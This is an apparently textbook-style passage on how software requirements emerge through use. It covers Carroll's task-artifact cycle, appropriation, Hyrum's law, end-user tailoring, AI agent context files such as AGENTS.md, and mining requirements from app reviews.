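When people use a spreadsheet to make decisions and not just to add up sums, somebody has to be able to audit the model. A director who signs a lease because of the August figure depends on its formulas being right. Anyone can check a ledger by adding up the columns, but a spreadsheet normally shows the results and hides the formulas. If a formula leaves out the last row, the total may still look plausible, and every what-if calculation repeats the mistake. Excel now has commands that draw arrows between a cell and the cells its formula uses, but their existence doesn't establish when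 people first felt the need to audit models. Accountants had always audited books, so only part of that need was new. The second turn of the spreadsheet's cycle is therefore more of an inference than the first.

Carroll describes how office software and office work changed each other. Early word processors imitated typewriters so that people could apply what they already knew about typing. Using them changed office tasks and prepared people for electronic calendars, calculators, mail and databases. Designers then moved to the "desktop", with its folders, stationery and waste baskets, which suited this wider range of work better. Desktop systems created new problems and possibilities, and designers responded with new ways of organising the screen. One was Rooms, a system based on an analysis of which programs and data people typically use at the same time.

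These turns included plenty of simple feedback. On the Lisa, an early desktop computer, users had to apply a "Tear Off" command to a "folder pad" to get a new folder. This confused people, and later products had a "Make New Folder" command instead, but the task of getting a new folder stayed the same.

Humphrey's principle depends on the premise that use changes the work, and both histories support it. They also suggest that some of the resulting requirements arrive too late to matter to the original project. Another company's product brought VisiCalc's idea to most businesses, and word processors took years to lead to desktops. The receptionists, though, thought of their new requirement within weeks. Carroll doesn't give a typical speed for the cycle or show that it continues at the same rate. The five requirements that arose from use at the two factories looked more like an early burst.

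### Listing what a design assumes

Carroll and Rosson thought designers could anticipate some of these effects. In *Getting Around the Task-Artifact Cycle* (1992), they proposed that designers should:

1. Write *scenarios*, short stories about a particular person doing a particular piece of work with the planned system.
2. List the *claims* in each scenario. A claim is a hypothesis that some feature of the system will have certain effects on the user, good and bad.
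3. Revise the design to keep the good effects and reduce the bad ones, then go through the scenarios again.

Designers make claims of this kind even if they never write them down. Carroll (1997), in *Human-Computer Interaction*, describes any system as embodying claims about its users' needs, abilities and activities. When designers write these claims out, colleagues can dispute them and testers can check them.

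Rosson and Carroll tried the method on a program for storing references to articles. Rosson built it, and Carroll acted as the user. In one scenario, somebody adds a conference paper by Lange and Moher and gives it a personal nickname. She can choose a name that means something to her, but people are unreliable at inventing names, so she may pick a quirky one, forget it and waste time searching. A designer could keep the nickname but add a search by author, so that if she forgets it she can still find the paper. The revised design has a possible downside too, because people who can search by author may stop giving papers nicknames.

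In another scenario, Rosson and Carroll worked out how the program would format references and realised that some formats require the date and place of a conference, which the program did not store. They found this requirement without waiting for an author to need the missing date. The example is encouraging, but it was an easy test of the method because Rosson and Carroll were its main advocates and already knew how researchers cite papers.

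### How far ahead a scenario can reach

Scenarios are most reliable when the task will stay much the same. Carroll describes how the industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss tested aircraft interiors for Lockheed by building a mock-up in a Manhattan warehouse. Dreyfuss hired a full load of "passengers" to spend ten hours in it, stowing luggage, eating meals and using the lavatories. The trial clarified requirements for seats, storage space and lavatory-door latches. Dreyfuss could plan the trial because he already knew what passengers do on a long flight.

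Predicting how a new tool will change its task is harder. Rosson and Carroll say that most early scenarios describe how to carry out basic tasks. Others emerge only once the design is detailed enough to suggest new goals, or to let someone imagine being puzzled by the system's response. In earlier work, they had found that about a dozen key scenarios made a good specification, but they were judging designs in progress and do not report how many of the users' later requirements the scenarios had predicted.

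To predict that the receptionists would want distances, the clinic's analyst would have had to guess that they would notice a list meant for auditors, come to trust it, use it to fill gaps and then find that travel time was the main obstacle. If she gave each step an even chance, given the steps before it, all four would have a probability of 1 in 16. She could have written that scenario but would have had little reason to choose it over dozens of others.

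A simulation can replace some of the guesses with observations. Carroll mentions a 1983 study by Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, who simulated speech recognition before the technology was available. Carroll and Aaronson likewise simulated an intelligent help system. A session with a simulated tool shows how people first react to it, but an office takes longer than that to reorganise its work. Carroll advises researchers to collect data over a significant period, so that they don't mistake a passing effect for a lasting one.

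*Scenario Based Design*, a page of design notes from Virginia Tech, reports that Lundblade found the value of scenarios varied with the writer and the writer's experience. It also cites Laughton's study of network information systems for education, which indicated that the approach did not cover every issue. A trial like the imagined one with sixty clinics could test the method if designers sealed their claims too, and observers later counted how many came true and how many important effects were missing from the claims.

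### Effects on other people, and the dispute over task analysis

A scenario about one person at one screen can leave out effects on everybody else. Carroll reports the criticism that making work easier can reduce the skill it requires, and with it a worker's status, pay or job security. Workers may help design such a system without realising it could have these effects. He also cites Grudin's point that the people who do the extra work for a shared system may not be the ones who benefit. Similarly, the clinic's list of nearby patients saves the receptionists time but makes patients in the villages, who never see the screen, wait longer. In *Becoming social*, Carroll extended scenario analysis from individual problem solving and learning to social causes and effects in organisations, so an analysis can include these patients if somebody thinks of them.

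Keeping the records takes a lot of work. Carroll asks who will write down the reasons for a design, given that they are often most useful to people who join later. Branham argues in *Whatever Became of Claims?* that disputes between incompatible worldviews in the study of human–computer interaction greatly affected the history of claims. The popularity of claims is therefore a poor guide to how well they predict anything.

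Scenarios differ from *task analysis*, the established practice of breaking work down into steps and smaller steps, in what they can describe. A breakdown of the receptionist's job on the day before installation contains only the steps she takes now, whereas a scenario can describe a day that has not happened yet. This helps only if the writer imagines that day roughly correctly. In the title of *Making use is more than a matter of task analysis*, Carroll (2002) rejects the view that scenarios are just task analysis, but he does not reject task analysis, which he had made a recurring step in the cycle in 1988.

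### When users change the tool themselves

In Carroll's account, designers build each new artifact. Wendy Mackay, another researcher in human–computer interaction, gave users a larger part in her doctoral thesis, *Users and Customizable Software: A Co-Adaptive Phenomenon* (1990). She used *co-adaptation* to mean that people adapt to software by learning to work in the way it requires, and also adapt the software to their own purposes, for example by changing its settings or using it in ways its designers did not plan. People who work with AI agents may also adapt in both directions.

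Spreadsheets illustrate Mackay's idea particularly well. An accountant learns to think in rows and columns, and she writes formulas that turn a general program into a model of her firm. When she needs a new calculation, she often writes it herself without telling anyone. Counting requests for new features would therefore underestimate how many requirements emerged, because users had already met some of them.

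Co-adaptation also makes it harder to say that the tool changed the task. Perhaps the accountant already wanted to try out different rents and adapted the spreadsheet to do it.

### Ruling out a trend already under way

Some large companies ran financial models on mainframe computers before VisiCalc, so what-if modelling might have spread without it as computers became cheaper. The people keenest on modelling may also have been the first to buy spreadsheets. Nardi and Miller's observation about users with no special interest in computers doesn't rule this out, since those users could still have been very interested in budgets. Carroll's history of the office has a similar problem, because screens and processors were improving over the same years.

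A change that follows a new tool's arrival may not have been caused by it. Suppose a firm prepared two versions of its budget in 1975, four in 1979 and eight in 1983. The number doubled after VisiCalc went on sale in 1979, but it had also doubled in the four years before. To see such a trend, researchers need records from before the tool arrived. Carroll mentions a 1984 study in which Kelley analysed office workers' desk calendars to work out what an electronic calendar should do. The clinic's old diaries could likewise show how the receptionists worked before they had the list. If the diaries contain pencilled notes about who could come at short notice, the receptionists were already choosing patients that way.

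Researchers also need a comparison group of similar people without the tool, like the clinics in the imagined trial that kept their paper diaries. A further experiment could identify which feature caused the change. Spreadsheet programs generally let users switch off automatic recalculation, so researchers could switch it off for half of a group of accountants and count how many alternatives each accountant tries.

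An experiment that switches off a spreadsheet's recalculation to see whether people try fewer alternatives would work best with beginners. People who have spent years asking what-if questions may keep asking them even when the answers take longer or have to be worked out on paper. If experienced accountants tried just as many alternatives without recalculation, the spreadsheet could still have changed their work earlier.

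## Uses the designers did not intend

The firm put the list of cancelled appointments in the clinic's program for the auditors, but receptionists unexpectedly used it to fill gaps in the schedule. Researchers call this *appropriation*, which here means using a system for purposes, or in ways, that its designers did not plan. Appropriation can start a task–artifact cycle, because people who find a new use for a tool soon need it to do that job better.

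Appropriation differs from error, workaround and customisation. A receptionist who books a patient into Tuesday when she meant Thursday has made an error, and she would undo it if she noticed. If the list sometimes drops a cancellation and she keeps a paper copy beside the screen, she is working around a defect. Once the firm repaired the list, she would throw the paper away but fill more gaps from the list. Customisation means using options that the designers supplied for the purpose, such as choosing a colour for urgent bookings. The designers planned for that choice, even if they did not know which colour somebody would pick.

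Misuse is harder to separate from appropriation, because calling a use misuse means judging that it wrongs somebody. Dix recalls in *Designing for Appropriation* (2007) that people used to avoid paying for a call from a public telephone by agreeing beforehand that two rings meant "come and pick me up". This was appropriation, but the telephone company would also have called it misuse.

Dourish (2003), in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, counts customisation as appropriation because he is interested in everything people do to fit a technology into their work. Salovaara (2008) prefers a narrower meaning, the invention of new purposes. The narrower meaning is more useful for finding requirements, because a new purpose brings a standard of success that the specification didn't include.

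Dix counts e-mailing web links or files to oneself as appropriation, because the designers of e-mail meant it for communicating with other people. He explains that bookmarks and e-mail folders are separate, and some people want to organise everything together. They are not working around a defect. Whether the practice is appropriation depends on the date, though. When Google introduced Gmail in 2004, it offered a gigabyte of space and encouraged people to keep their messages and search them later. Someone who stored a file in Gmail was doing roughly what its designers had in mind, although the same act in 1994 would have been an appropriation. Dix's other example, e-mailing a file to a colleague at the next desk, is weaker, because the sender is still communicating with someone else, though at an unusually short distance.

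### Whether a system has intended uses

An unplanned use is one that departs from the designers' plan, and researchers disagree about how much that plan explains. DeSanctis and Poole (1994), in *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, developed *adaptive structuration theory*, which researchers have applied mainly to technologies for groups, such as programs that help people in a meeting collect ideas and vote on them. In this theory, designers build social structures into a system, some of them rules, such as a voting procedure, and others resources, such as stored data or a shared screen. The system also has a *spirit*, which Dourish loosely paraphrases as the designers' expectations about how people will use it. Users choose which structures to use, and this appropriation is "faithful" or "unfaithful" depending on how closely it matches what the designers built in.

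AURA Lab's *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, a university summary, describes a department whose decision system hides who said what so that people can judge ideas on their merits. One team uses the anonymity to raise concerns candidly, while another uses the ranking tool to approve whatever the manager already wanted. Both teams use the features exactly as the manual describes, so a list of features would not show that only the first team follows the system's spirit, or intended purpose.

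Measuring faithfulness is difficult. *Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration* presents a questionnaire on how faithfully users believe they have appropriated a system, but the second team might sincerely rate itself highly. Unfaithful use can also have good results, as when the receptionists used the auditors' list unfaithfully and more patients saw a doctor.

Orlikowski (2000) argues in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* that people produce structures, meaning rules and resources, through repeated use of a system, and that the system itself contains none. A voting procedure is only code until people regularly vote with it, and then it becomes a rule. She calls the structures people produce this way a *technology-in-practice*, and one program can have several.

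Orlikowski's main evidence comes from Lotus Notes, a program released in 1989 that combined e-mail with shared discussion databases. Its five developers, at a company called Iris, used the program to work together while they were building it. A large consulting firm, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, then bought thousands of copies so that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems separately. *Learning from Notes, by Wanda J Orlikowski*, a newsletter's account of her earlier paper on Alpha (1992), says she studied what people there thought the purchase was for.

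The roughly 40 people in Alpha's technology group took to Notes readily, exchanging solutions to technical problems and building their own databases. Most of the consultants Orlikowski studied barely used it. She followed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after their training, and they used Notes for an average of two minutes a day, usually to check for e-mail. Some doubted that it was relevant to their work, which they saw as managing relationships with clients. Others avoided it because the firm expected them, unlike the technologists, to bill nearly every hour to a client, and they did not think they could bill time spent on Notes.

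Alpha is good evidence that a program's features do not determine what people do with it. It is weaker evidence that intended uses have no influence, since the executive who bought Notes plainly intended people to share knowledge, and the technologists did so. Orlikowski accepts that designers build their expectations into a system and that users sometimes follow them, but she objects to treating those expectations as a fixed set of options from which users choose. She also accepts that users' freedom has limits. People can use tax software to print blank forms or learn the tax code, but they cannot make it add up their income more "creatively". An air traffic controller has less freedom with a workstation than someone with a computer at home.

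Dourish begins with people's work instead of the designers' plans. He helped build Placeless Documents, a system where users organise documents by attaching their own labels and can also attach small pieces of code that change how a document behaves. When users combine these pieces, nobody can predict everything the system will do, and "the privileged position of the 'designer' dissolves". This argument is convincing for a system that users assemble from parts, but much less so for a ticket machine.

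Dix accepts the idea of intended uses. He wants designers to explain their intentions to users, so that people who break a system's rules can still respect the reasons for them.

For someone looking for requirements, these positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. What the firm planned is a historical fact that its documents and staff can help establish, and we need that fact to call the receptionists' use unplanned. But nobody can judge from the plan whether the new use is worth supporting.

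### When people stop experimenting

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new technologies after introducing them. They found that users explored and modified a technology for a relatively brief period, after which routine limited further change. Many researchers had assumed that adaptation was gradual and continuous. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, which presents the research to managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that effort fell dramatically after the first few months of use. Later, users often returned to unresolved problems or met new ones, which set off further spurts of change.

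This fits the two factory machines, where requests based on what users had learned also came early. Running out of things to fix cannot fully explain this timing. Orlikowski recalls that in the 1994 study, habits set quickly and resisted change even though the technologies were still causing problems. The companies were pressing for higher productivity, technical support staff were unavailable, and users preferred technologies that stayed the same. A clinic that stops asking for changes in its fourth month may therefore still have unmet requirements.

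MIT Sloan Management Review describes a similar uneven pattern in several leading Japanese organisations, but their managers actively exploited it. The clinic could do something similar by setting aside a week, six months after installation, for staff to question how they use the program.

The studies looked at adaptation in general, including repairs and changes to working procedures, so the timing may be different for new uses. The receptionists, for example, took some weeks to start filling gaps from the list. A public website also keeps gaining new users, so some of its users are always in their first few months.

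### How a habit became a button

Twitter opened to the public in July 2006 as a service for posting messages of up to 140 characters, with no command for passing on someone else's message. By 2007 some users were copying other people's messages into their own and crediting the author, and many later adopted the form "RT @" followed by the author's name. In August 2009 the company announced that it would build this practice into the service, and in November it began introducing a retweet button.

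Twitter's retweet button passed on the original message unaltered, under its author's name. This stopped people from garbling messages as they copied them. But many users had been adding their own comments, and the button didn't allow this, so they kept copying by hand. Twitter introduced a way to retweet with a comment in April 2015, more than five years after it introduced the button.

Twitter's users established other conventions in the same way. They put an @ sign in front of a name to address someone, and the company later turned these names into links and collected the replies addressed to each user. In August 2007 Chris Messina, a designer who did not work for Twitter, proposed marking topics with a # sign. The company began linking these hashtags to search results in July 2009.

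E-mail programs had offered a "forward" command for years, so a designer could have guessed that people would want to pass messages on. It would have been harder to guess how much they would want to comment while doing so. By 2009 the company could see this requirement, because the copied messages were public and many contained comments, but it still chose a design that did not meet it.

Most appropriations leave less evidence. Dix describes onCue, a desktop tool from the dot-com years that examined any text the user copied and offered matching services, such as a telephone directory for a name. When one enthusiastic user wanted to look up a name that was not in any document, he would open an empty document, type the name and copy it so that onCue would respond. He saw this as little of a problem and was rather proud of the trick, so he would probably never have complained. The designers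 learned of it only because someone interviewed him. In the second release, clicking the onCue icon opened a box to type in, which Dix says seems obvious in retrospect.

Designers can also leave room for uses that nobody has thought of yet. The administrator of a small online shop asked for a flag to mark incomplete orders. Dix and his colleagues instead gave her a choice of icons with no fixed meanings, and a field for notes. At first staff labelled some orders "book out of stock". Later they gave those orders their own icon and wrote the book's title in the notes, which produced a list of books to reorder. Dix infers this from the records, because staff had left and he could not ask them. If he is right, a new requirement emerged and the users met it without telling anybody.

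### Hyrum's law

People can also come to depend on a system's behaviour without noticing. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed this among programmers who use an *interface*, the set of commands through which one program uses another. He said that once an interface has enough users, each behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whether or not it is guaranteed in the documentation. His colleague Titus Winters named this *Hyrum's law*.

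Suppose the clinic's list happens to show the newest cancellations at the top. The specification does not mention the order, and the programmer never thought about it. The receptionists learn to glance at the first three lines. The firm then makes the program faster, the list comes out in alphabetical order, and the receptionists start missing cancellations. The new version still meets the specification, but the old order had become a requirement because the receptionists relied on it.

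In the programming language Python, dictionaries store values under names, such as telephone numbers under patients' names. Programmers traditionally could not rely on the order in which a dictionary returned its contents. Version 3.6, released in 2016, stored dictionaries more compactly to save memory, and as a side effect they returned items in the order the programmer had added them. The documentation warned people not to rely on this order, but version 3.7 guaranteed it in 2018.

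The designers of Go, Google's programming language, took the opposite approach. Go deliberately varies the order in which programs go through the equivalent structure, so a programmer who relies on a particular order is likely to find out during testing. This prevents the dependence from forming, but it works only where the designers have noticed the behaviour and can vary it without causing harm. Shuffling a clinic's list every morning, for example, would disrupt the clinic's work.

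Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Like Humphrey's principle, it is hard to refute if taken literally, because "somebody" could be a single programmer whom nobody has found. It is useful in practice as a warning that a specification understates what a widely used system has to keep doing.

### Which unplanned uses to support

If every use that somebody depended on were a requirement, the telephone company would have had to protect the two free rings. Both the number of people who rely on a use and what each would lose without it are relevant. The onCue designers added their box after talking to one user, which was reasonable because the box was simple and others might want it too. A receptionist with poor eyesight may be the only person who relies on an accidental way of enlarging the screen, and she may be unable to work without it.

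Somebody also has to ask who loses out from an unintended use, since the people who benefit will not necessarily mention it. Dix cites salesmen who enter a "phantom order" to hold stock for a loyal customer and withdraw it later. This may well help the company's sales, as he says, but another customer may hear that the goods have run out.

Dourish describes engineers designing a bridge who had to file documents under their organisation's official categories. One of them decided to put a document under "Drainage", where it did not belong, because he would never find it in the correct category. That helped him, but a different team might need the document years later. Dourish and his colleagues built a prototype that stored each group's changes as a separate layer over the official categories. The engineers could file things their own way, and outsiders could switch the layer off. Changing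 the design can sometimes resolve a conflict between users and other people.

Someone must also have the authority to accept an unintended use. Suppose one receptionist logs in at eight and everybody uses her session all day because logging in is slow. Dix says this habit may be fine if the login is only for security and nobody leaves the machine unattended. At the clinic, the login also records who has opened a patient's notes. The firm could easily make shared sessions official, but it has no right to give up the patients' protection, and neither does the practice manager if the law requires the record. The clinic can reject shared sessions and still meet the receptionists' legitimate need to change users quickly. Dix suggests a similar solution, a single secure login with a fast way to swap between people.

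If the clinic forbids shared sessions, it should explain why. Dix accepts that people must operate some systems exactly as designed, particularly where safety depends on it, but he expects them to bypass controls whose purpose they do not understand, citing Chernobyl as an example.

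## Systems that users can change themselves

The online shop's staff could mark books for reordering without asking a programmer because Dix and his colleagues had given them icons with no fixed meanings. If new requirements will keep appearing after delivery, designers can plan for them by delivering a product that users can adapt themselves.

*Tailoring* means users changing a system's behaviour themselves after delivery. *Tailorable Groupware* (Mørch, Stiemerling and Wulf, 1998) describes it as further developing a program during use to meet needs that the original design did not account for. The receptionists who filled gaps from the auditors' list did not change the program, so they had not tailored it. Tailoring is harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Austin Henderson and Morten Kyng (1991) proposed that people tailor a system when they change parts of it that normally stay stable.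 By this test, a secretary who puts one letter in a larger font is using her word processor, but one who changes the template for all future letters is tailoring it. According to *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring* (Kahler, 2001), Henderson and Kyng admitted that some cases could count as either.

Fischer and Giaccardi (2004), in *Meta-Design*, use the term *meta-design* for designers' work of creating the technical and social conditions in which users can go on designing a system for as long as it exists. At "design time", developers can only imagine the work that people will be doing at "use time". They therefore want developers to "underdesign", leaving parts for users to finish, and warn that this is no less work than building a complete system. Their example of a closed system is the city-building game SimCity, where players can reduce crime only by adding police stations. Players cannot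 try spending more on social services, because the game's designers did not think of it.

*Participatory design* also involves users in design, but mainly before delivery, when they work with the developers, propose alternatives and imagine the system in use. If the clinic's receptionists had spent a few afternoons sketching screens with the analyst, they would probably have drawn one with two names in a slot, but not one with distances on it. Meta-design is meant to deal with requirements like the distances, which emerge only in use.

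### From settings to new code

Anders Mørch distinguished three levels of tailoring in 1995, which Kahler summarises. The clinic's list of cancelled appointments can illustrate all of them.

*Customisation* stays within the options that the designers supplied, as when a receptionist sets the list to show the newest cancellations first.

*Integration* means joining existing pieces. One way to do this is with a macro, a stored sequence of commands that the computer can replay. The receptionist records a macro that copies the waiting patients' postcodes into a mapping program and copies the distances back.

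*Extension* means adding new code. One of the doctors, who programs at weekends, writes a routine that ranks patients by both distance and time waited, so that people in the villages do not always come last.

Henderson and Kyng made nearly the same distinctions. In their version, users choose between behaviours the designers anticipated, build new behaviours from existing pieces, or alter the system itself.

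Customisation can meet only the requirements that designers anticipated. The distances needed at least integration, and far fewer people can write a macro than can tick a box. Mørch and colleagues report that participants at their workshop agreed that deep tailoring is often a barrier to end users. One participant, Tim Mansfield, had tested a tailorable data-display system and found that many users avoided its advanced functions even though they judged the tailoring support useful. There are also requirements that no receptionist could meet, since no macro will make the clinic's program distinguish between twins, for example.

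Allan MacLean and his colleagues at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, tried to make systems easier for users to change. In their system, Buttons (1990), each button on the screen contained a small piece of code that ran when somebody pressed it. According to a blog post, *Buttons and the Tailoring Culture* (2013), people could put buttons on the desktop, inside documents or in an e-mail to a colleague. The first buttons held only code in the programming language Lisp. Users could change the appearance of later buttons and alter values called "parameters" without touching the code.

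A receptionist with such a system might receive a button that prints today's gaps, copy it, change "today" to "tomorrow", relabel it and send it on, all without writing any Lisp. MacLean and his colleagues counted nine techniques of this kind, each a little harder than the last, and called them a "slope of tailorability". They claimed that people with little or no programming experience could modify various aspects of the buttons. Someone who wanted a button for a new purpose still needed a programmer.

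### Seeds

When many people tailor one system, somebody has to tidy up. Fischer and Ostwald (2002), in *Seeding, Evolutionary Growth, and Reseeding*, describe a cycle for this:

1. *Seeding.* Developers and future users build a first version. They make it as complete as they can but expect it to have gaps.
2. *Evolutionary growth.* People use the seed for their work and add to it, while the developers stay out of it. Users are solving today's problem, so their additions often fit together badly.
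3. *Reseeding.* When growth no longer goes smoothly, developers and users sort through the additions, generalise the useful ones and build them into a new seed.

Participatory design has a place in this cycle. *Seeding, evolutionary growth and reseeding*, by Fischer, McCall and colleagues, describes an earlier version in which developers and people who know the field create the seed together.

Fischer and Ostwald applied the cycle to university courses. Students added discussions, references and definitions to a shared website during the semester. Before the next semester, the teachers combined this material with that of earlier classes and could add functions that had proved necessary. Open-source software often grows in a similar way, as patches accumulate until somebody produces a new major version that incorporates them properly.

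A firm with hundreds of clinics could also use reseeding to find requirements. If twenty clinics have each written a macro for distances, that is better evidence of a need than twenty polite survey answers, because people spent their own time on the macros. Collected macros would, however, reveal only the requirements of people who write them. The evidence that the cycle works is also limited, because Fischer and Ostwald rely largely on systems from their own group at the University of Colorado, and the users were often students whose course required them to contribute.

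### Who tailors, and why

In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) studied 51 staff, including managers, secretaries and programmers, at Project Athena, a large network of workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over four months she interviewed each person for about an hour in their office, gave them questionnaires and went through their customisation files with them. She counted as customisation only changes that lasted from one session to the next and required no code. The table lists some of the reasons they gave for customising or not customising, with the share of the 51 who mentioned each.

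| What led people to customise | Share | What held them back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that they kept repeating something | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Making a changed system behave as before | 43% | Too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something had become too annoying | 41% | A system upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| Seeing something neat | 39% | Lack of interest | 12% |
| Something broke | 29% | Poor documentation | 10% |
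| Thinking of something new | 22% | Not knowing yet what they needed | 4% |

Much of this tailoring preserved old habits rather than meeting new requirements. Everyone who had customised anything had done so partly for this reason, sometimes by making new software behave like the old. The people who noticed themselves repeating something are more like the component placer's operators, who grew tired of retyping coordinates. The 22% who thought of something new are the closest to the receptionists with their list.

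Only two people said that they did not yet know what they needed. This is weak evidence against Humphrey at most, because people who do not yet know what they want are unlikely to give that as a reason for leaving the settings alone.

The percentages are rough because Mackay did not show participants a list of reasons, so each figure counts only those who brought the reason up themselves. During the four months the staff also went through a reorganisation, an office move and a major software upgrade, which must have given them unusually many reasons to adjust things. They were not typical office workers either, since 12 of the 51 were systems programmers and Mackay calls the staff lead users of highly customisable software. For both reasons, a clinic can expect less tailoring.

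She found that people are most likely to customise a program when they first learn it, which is when they know least about what they will want from it. She advises managers to give people time later to stop and think about how they work. The week that the clinic might set aside after six months would be one such time.

All 51 people had borrowed customisation files from colleagues. In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay reports that users at two sites actively shared such files, and that a small percentage of them did most of the sharing. The clinic may therefore need only one receptionist who enjoys customising software, though the others will then adopt her ideas about how to work.

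### What tailoring costs

One of Mackay's participants customised only when he had free time, because if something went wrong he would "take a productivity hit". His caution is reasonable, since a macro that takes two hours to write and saves one minute a day needs 120 working days to save as much time as it took to write, provided nothing breaks it. This may be why the staff of one manager in the study prepared cheat sheets instead, which she described as "customizing themselves rather than the software".

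Users' local versions of a system also become inconsistent with one another. *Changing Rooms*, a magazine column about Henderson's work, compares the problem to paper files, which people can fold, staple and arrange as they like until somebody else has to find something in them. If one receptionist marks urgent bookings in red and another uses red for cancellations, a temporary colleague will eventually mistake an urgent booking for a cancellation and turn the patient away. *Tailoring Overview*, a customer guide from the software company IFS, warns that deeper tailoring generally makes each update more work.

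Macros weaken security because a file that can carry a useful macro can also carry a harmful one. The Melissa virus of 1999 was a macro in a Word document. When someone opened the document, the macro emailed it to the first 50 people in that person's address book. Well-meant tailoring can also do harm. The receptionist who sends postcodes to a mapping service may be telling an outside company where the clinic's patients live, information she would never have given out by telephone.

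Fischer and Giaccardi insist that meta-design does not transfer responsibility for good design to the user. But a software firm short of money may respond to every complaint by telling users to fix the problem themselves with the macro editor. A receptionist who fixes the program is then doing the firm's work, probably without being paid for it, and when she leaves her job, nobody understands her macros.

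*End-User Development as Adaptive Maintenance*, which draws on two case studies, raises the more basic question of how developers should decide what users should be able to change. Developers have to predict which parts will need changing, which is an easier form of Humphrey's problem. The clinic's firm had to let a macro read the postcodes, but it did not have to foresee that anybody would want distances.

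### Instructions in plain language

Lieberman, Paternò and colleagues expected in *End-User Development* (2006) that within a few years the goal would move from making systems easy to use to making them easy for users to develop. Language models have brought this much closer. The practice manager whose agent booked patients into the doctors' lunch breaks can add "Never book anyone between 12:30 and 1:30" to its standing instructions, without needing a lunch setting or a macro. If the agent can write code, she may even be able to get the doctor's ranking routine by describing it in a few sentences.

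Plain language flattens the slope of tailorability, but it costs some certainty. A setting does the same thing every time, whereas a model has to interpret a sentence and may get it wrong. Her sentence can be wrong too. If one doctor eats at two, an agent that follows the rule perfectly will still book over his lunch. (An agent that asked her about lunch before booking might have spared her the rule.)

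Programmers have gone furthest with this. They keep *context files*, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's *repository*, the shared store of its code and history. A coding agent reads the file at the start of each session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories, written for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. A typical file ran to a few hundred words. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of the files had changed after being added, and successive changes typically came one to three days apart. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

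Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues infer that developers extend context files as they meet new requirements. They reason that somebody struggling to get a prompt to work would make many changes in one sitting. The timing of the changes supports this inference but cannot show when a requirement began. The projects were on average between 2.7 and 4.3 years old when they adopted context files, so most teams must already have had firm habits. In one addition the researchers reproduce, a team tells its agent to write tests for every change and run them before saving the work. That team had very likely wanted tests for years but had not had to tell a machine so. Many of the additions are probably unspoken requirements that came out only because an agent, unlike a new colleague, had not picked them up by watching the rest of the team. Plenty more may remain unspoken, since only 14.8% of the 332 files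 read more closely contained anything about security, while 75.9% contained instructions about testing.

It is doubtful that the files improve the work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran several coding agents on two collections of programming tasks and found that context files did not significantly improve performance. The agents followed the instructions, so they tested and explored the code more thoroughly. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried two agents on three Python repositories and also detected no gain in correctness. That experiment could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so a smaller, useful gain is still possible. One way of supplying the context reduced how often agents needlessly ran every test in the project.

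The files can also deteriorate over time because people add to them much more than they remove. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that classes the results of both experiments as null or conflicting, advises teams to measure what their context files do and to maintain them like configuration. Its author admits keeping a file that contained three inconsistent counts of its own library's contents.

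These null results matter less for requirements than they seem to. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, one of the two collections that Gloaguen and colleagues used, judge an agent's code by running tests that were set before the agent started. Context files often include instructions that no test checks, such as where to put new files or which library to avoid. An agent could follow every instruction, satisfy the team and still get the same score as it would without the file. To find out whether the files work as intended, researchers could count how often a team has to correct an agent about the same thing, with and without the file.

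## Finding requirements in reviews, support messages and usage logs

*Crowd-based requirements engineering* means drawing requirements from large numbers of users, through what they write and records of how they use a system. For example, a firm that sells its program to hundreds of clinics cannot send an analyst to observe every reception desk, but it can read the clinics' messages and have the program record what receptionists do with it.

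*Explicit feedback* is what people write about a system, in reviews, on forums or to a help desk. *Implicit feedback* is what they do with it, as recorded in its logs. Either can show traces of all four kinds of missing requirement.

| Kind of missing requirement | What a receptionist might write | What the log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken | "It won't let me put two people in one slot" | Second names typed into the notes on other patients' bookings |
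| Unrecognised | "It thinks the twins are one child" | Staff changing one child's first name back and forth |
| Use-created | "Can the cancellations list show who lives nearby?" | Receptionists opening the auditors' list forty times a day |
| Outside change | "Where do we put the health authority's new code?" | Every clinic typing codes into the notes from the same week |

Neither column shows which kind a requirement is. The complaint about two people in one slot would read the same whether the receptionists had double-booked for years or first thought of it yesterday. The log is least useful for requirements created by use, because it shows that people use the list but not that they want distances on it.

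### What people write in app reviews

Most of the research is on app reviews, which are public and plentiful. Pagano and Maalej, in *User Feedback in the AppStore*, collected 1,126,453 reviews of 1,100 popular iPhone apps in 2012. Two researchers independently read a random sample of 1,100 reviews and discussed their disagreements. Praise appeared in 75% of the sample, bug reports in 10% and requests for a missing feature in 7%. 31% of the sample contained a request, a bug report or a complaint about something specific.

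The share that reveals a new requirement must be smaller, because developers already know about many of the missing features and have postponed them. The reviews are also short, with a median of 61 characters.

People wrote most of their reviews in the first few days after a release. These early reviews are useful for learning what an update broke. Pagano and Maalej noticed frequent complaints about changed or removed features, which they took as a sign that people had got used to particular ways of working. Early reviews are less useful for finding requirements that take weeks to form, as the receptionists' wish for distances did, although someone reviewing a new version may have used the app for years.

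Unhappy reviewers also often leave out what they were doing with the app, which is what developers most need to know. Reviews that described a situation in which the app had helped averaged 4.85 stars, while bug reports averaged 1.84.

### From ten thousand reviews to a short list

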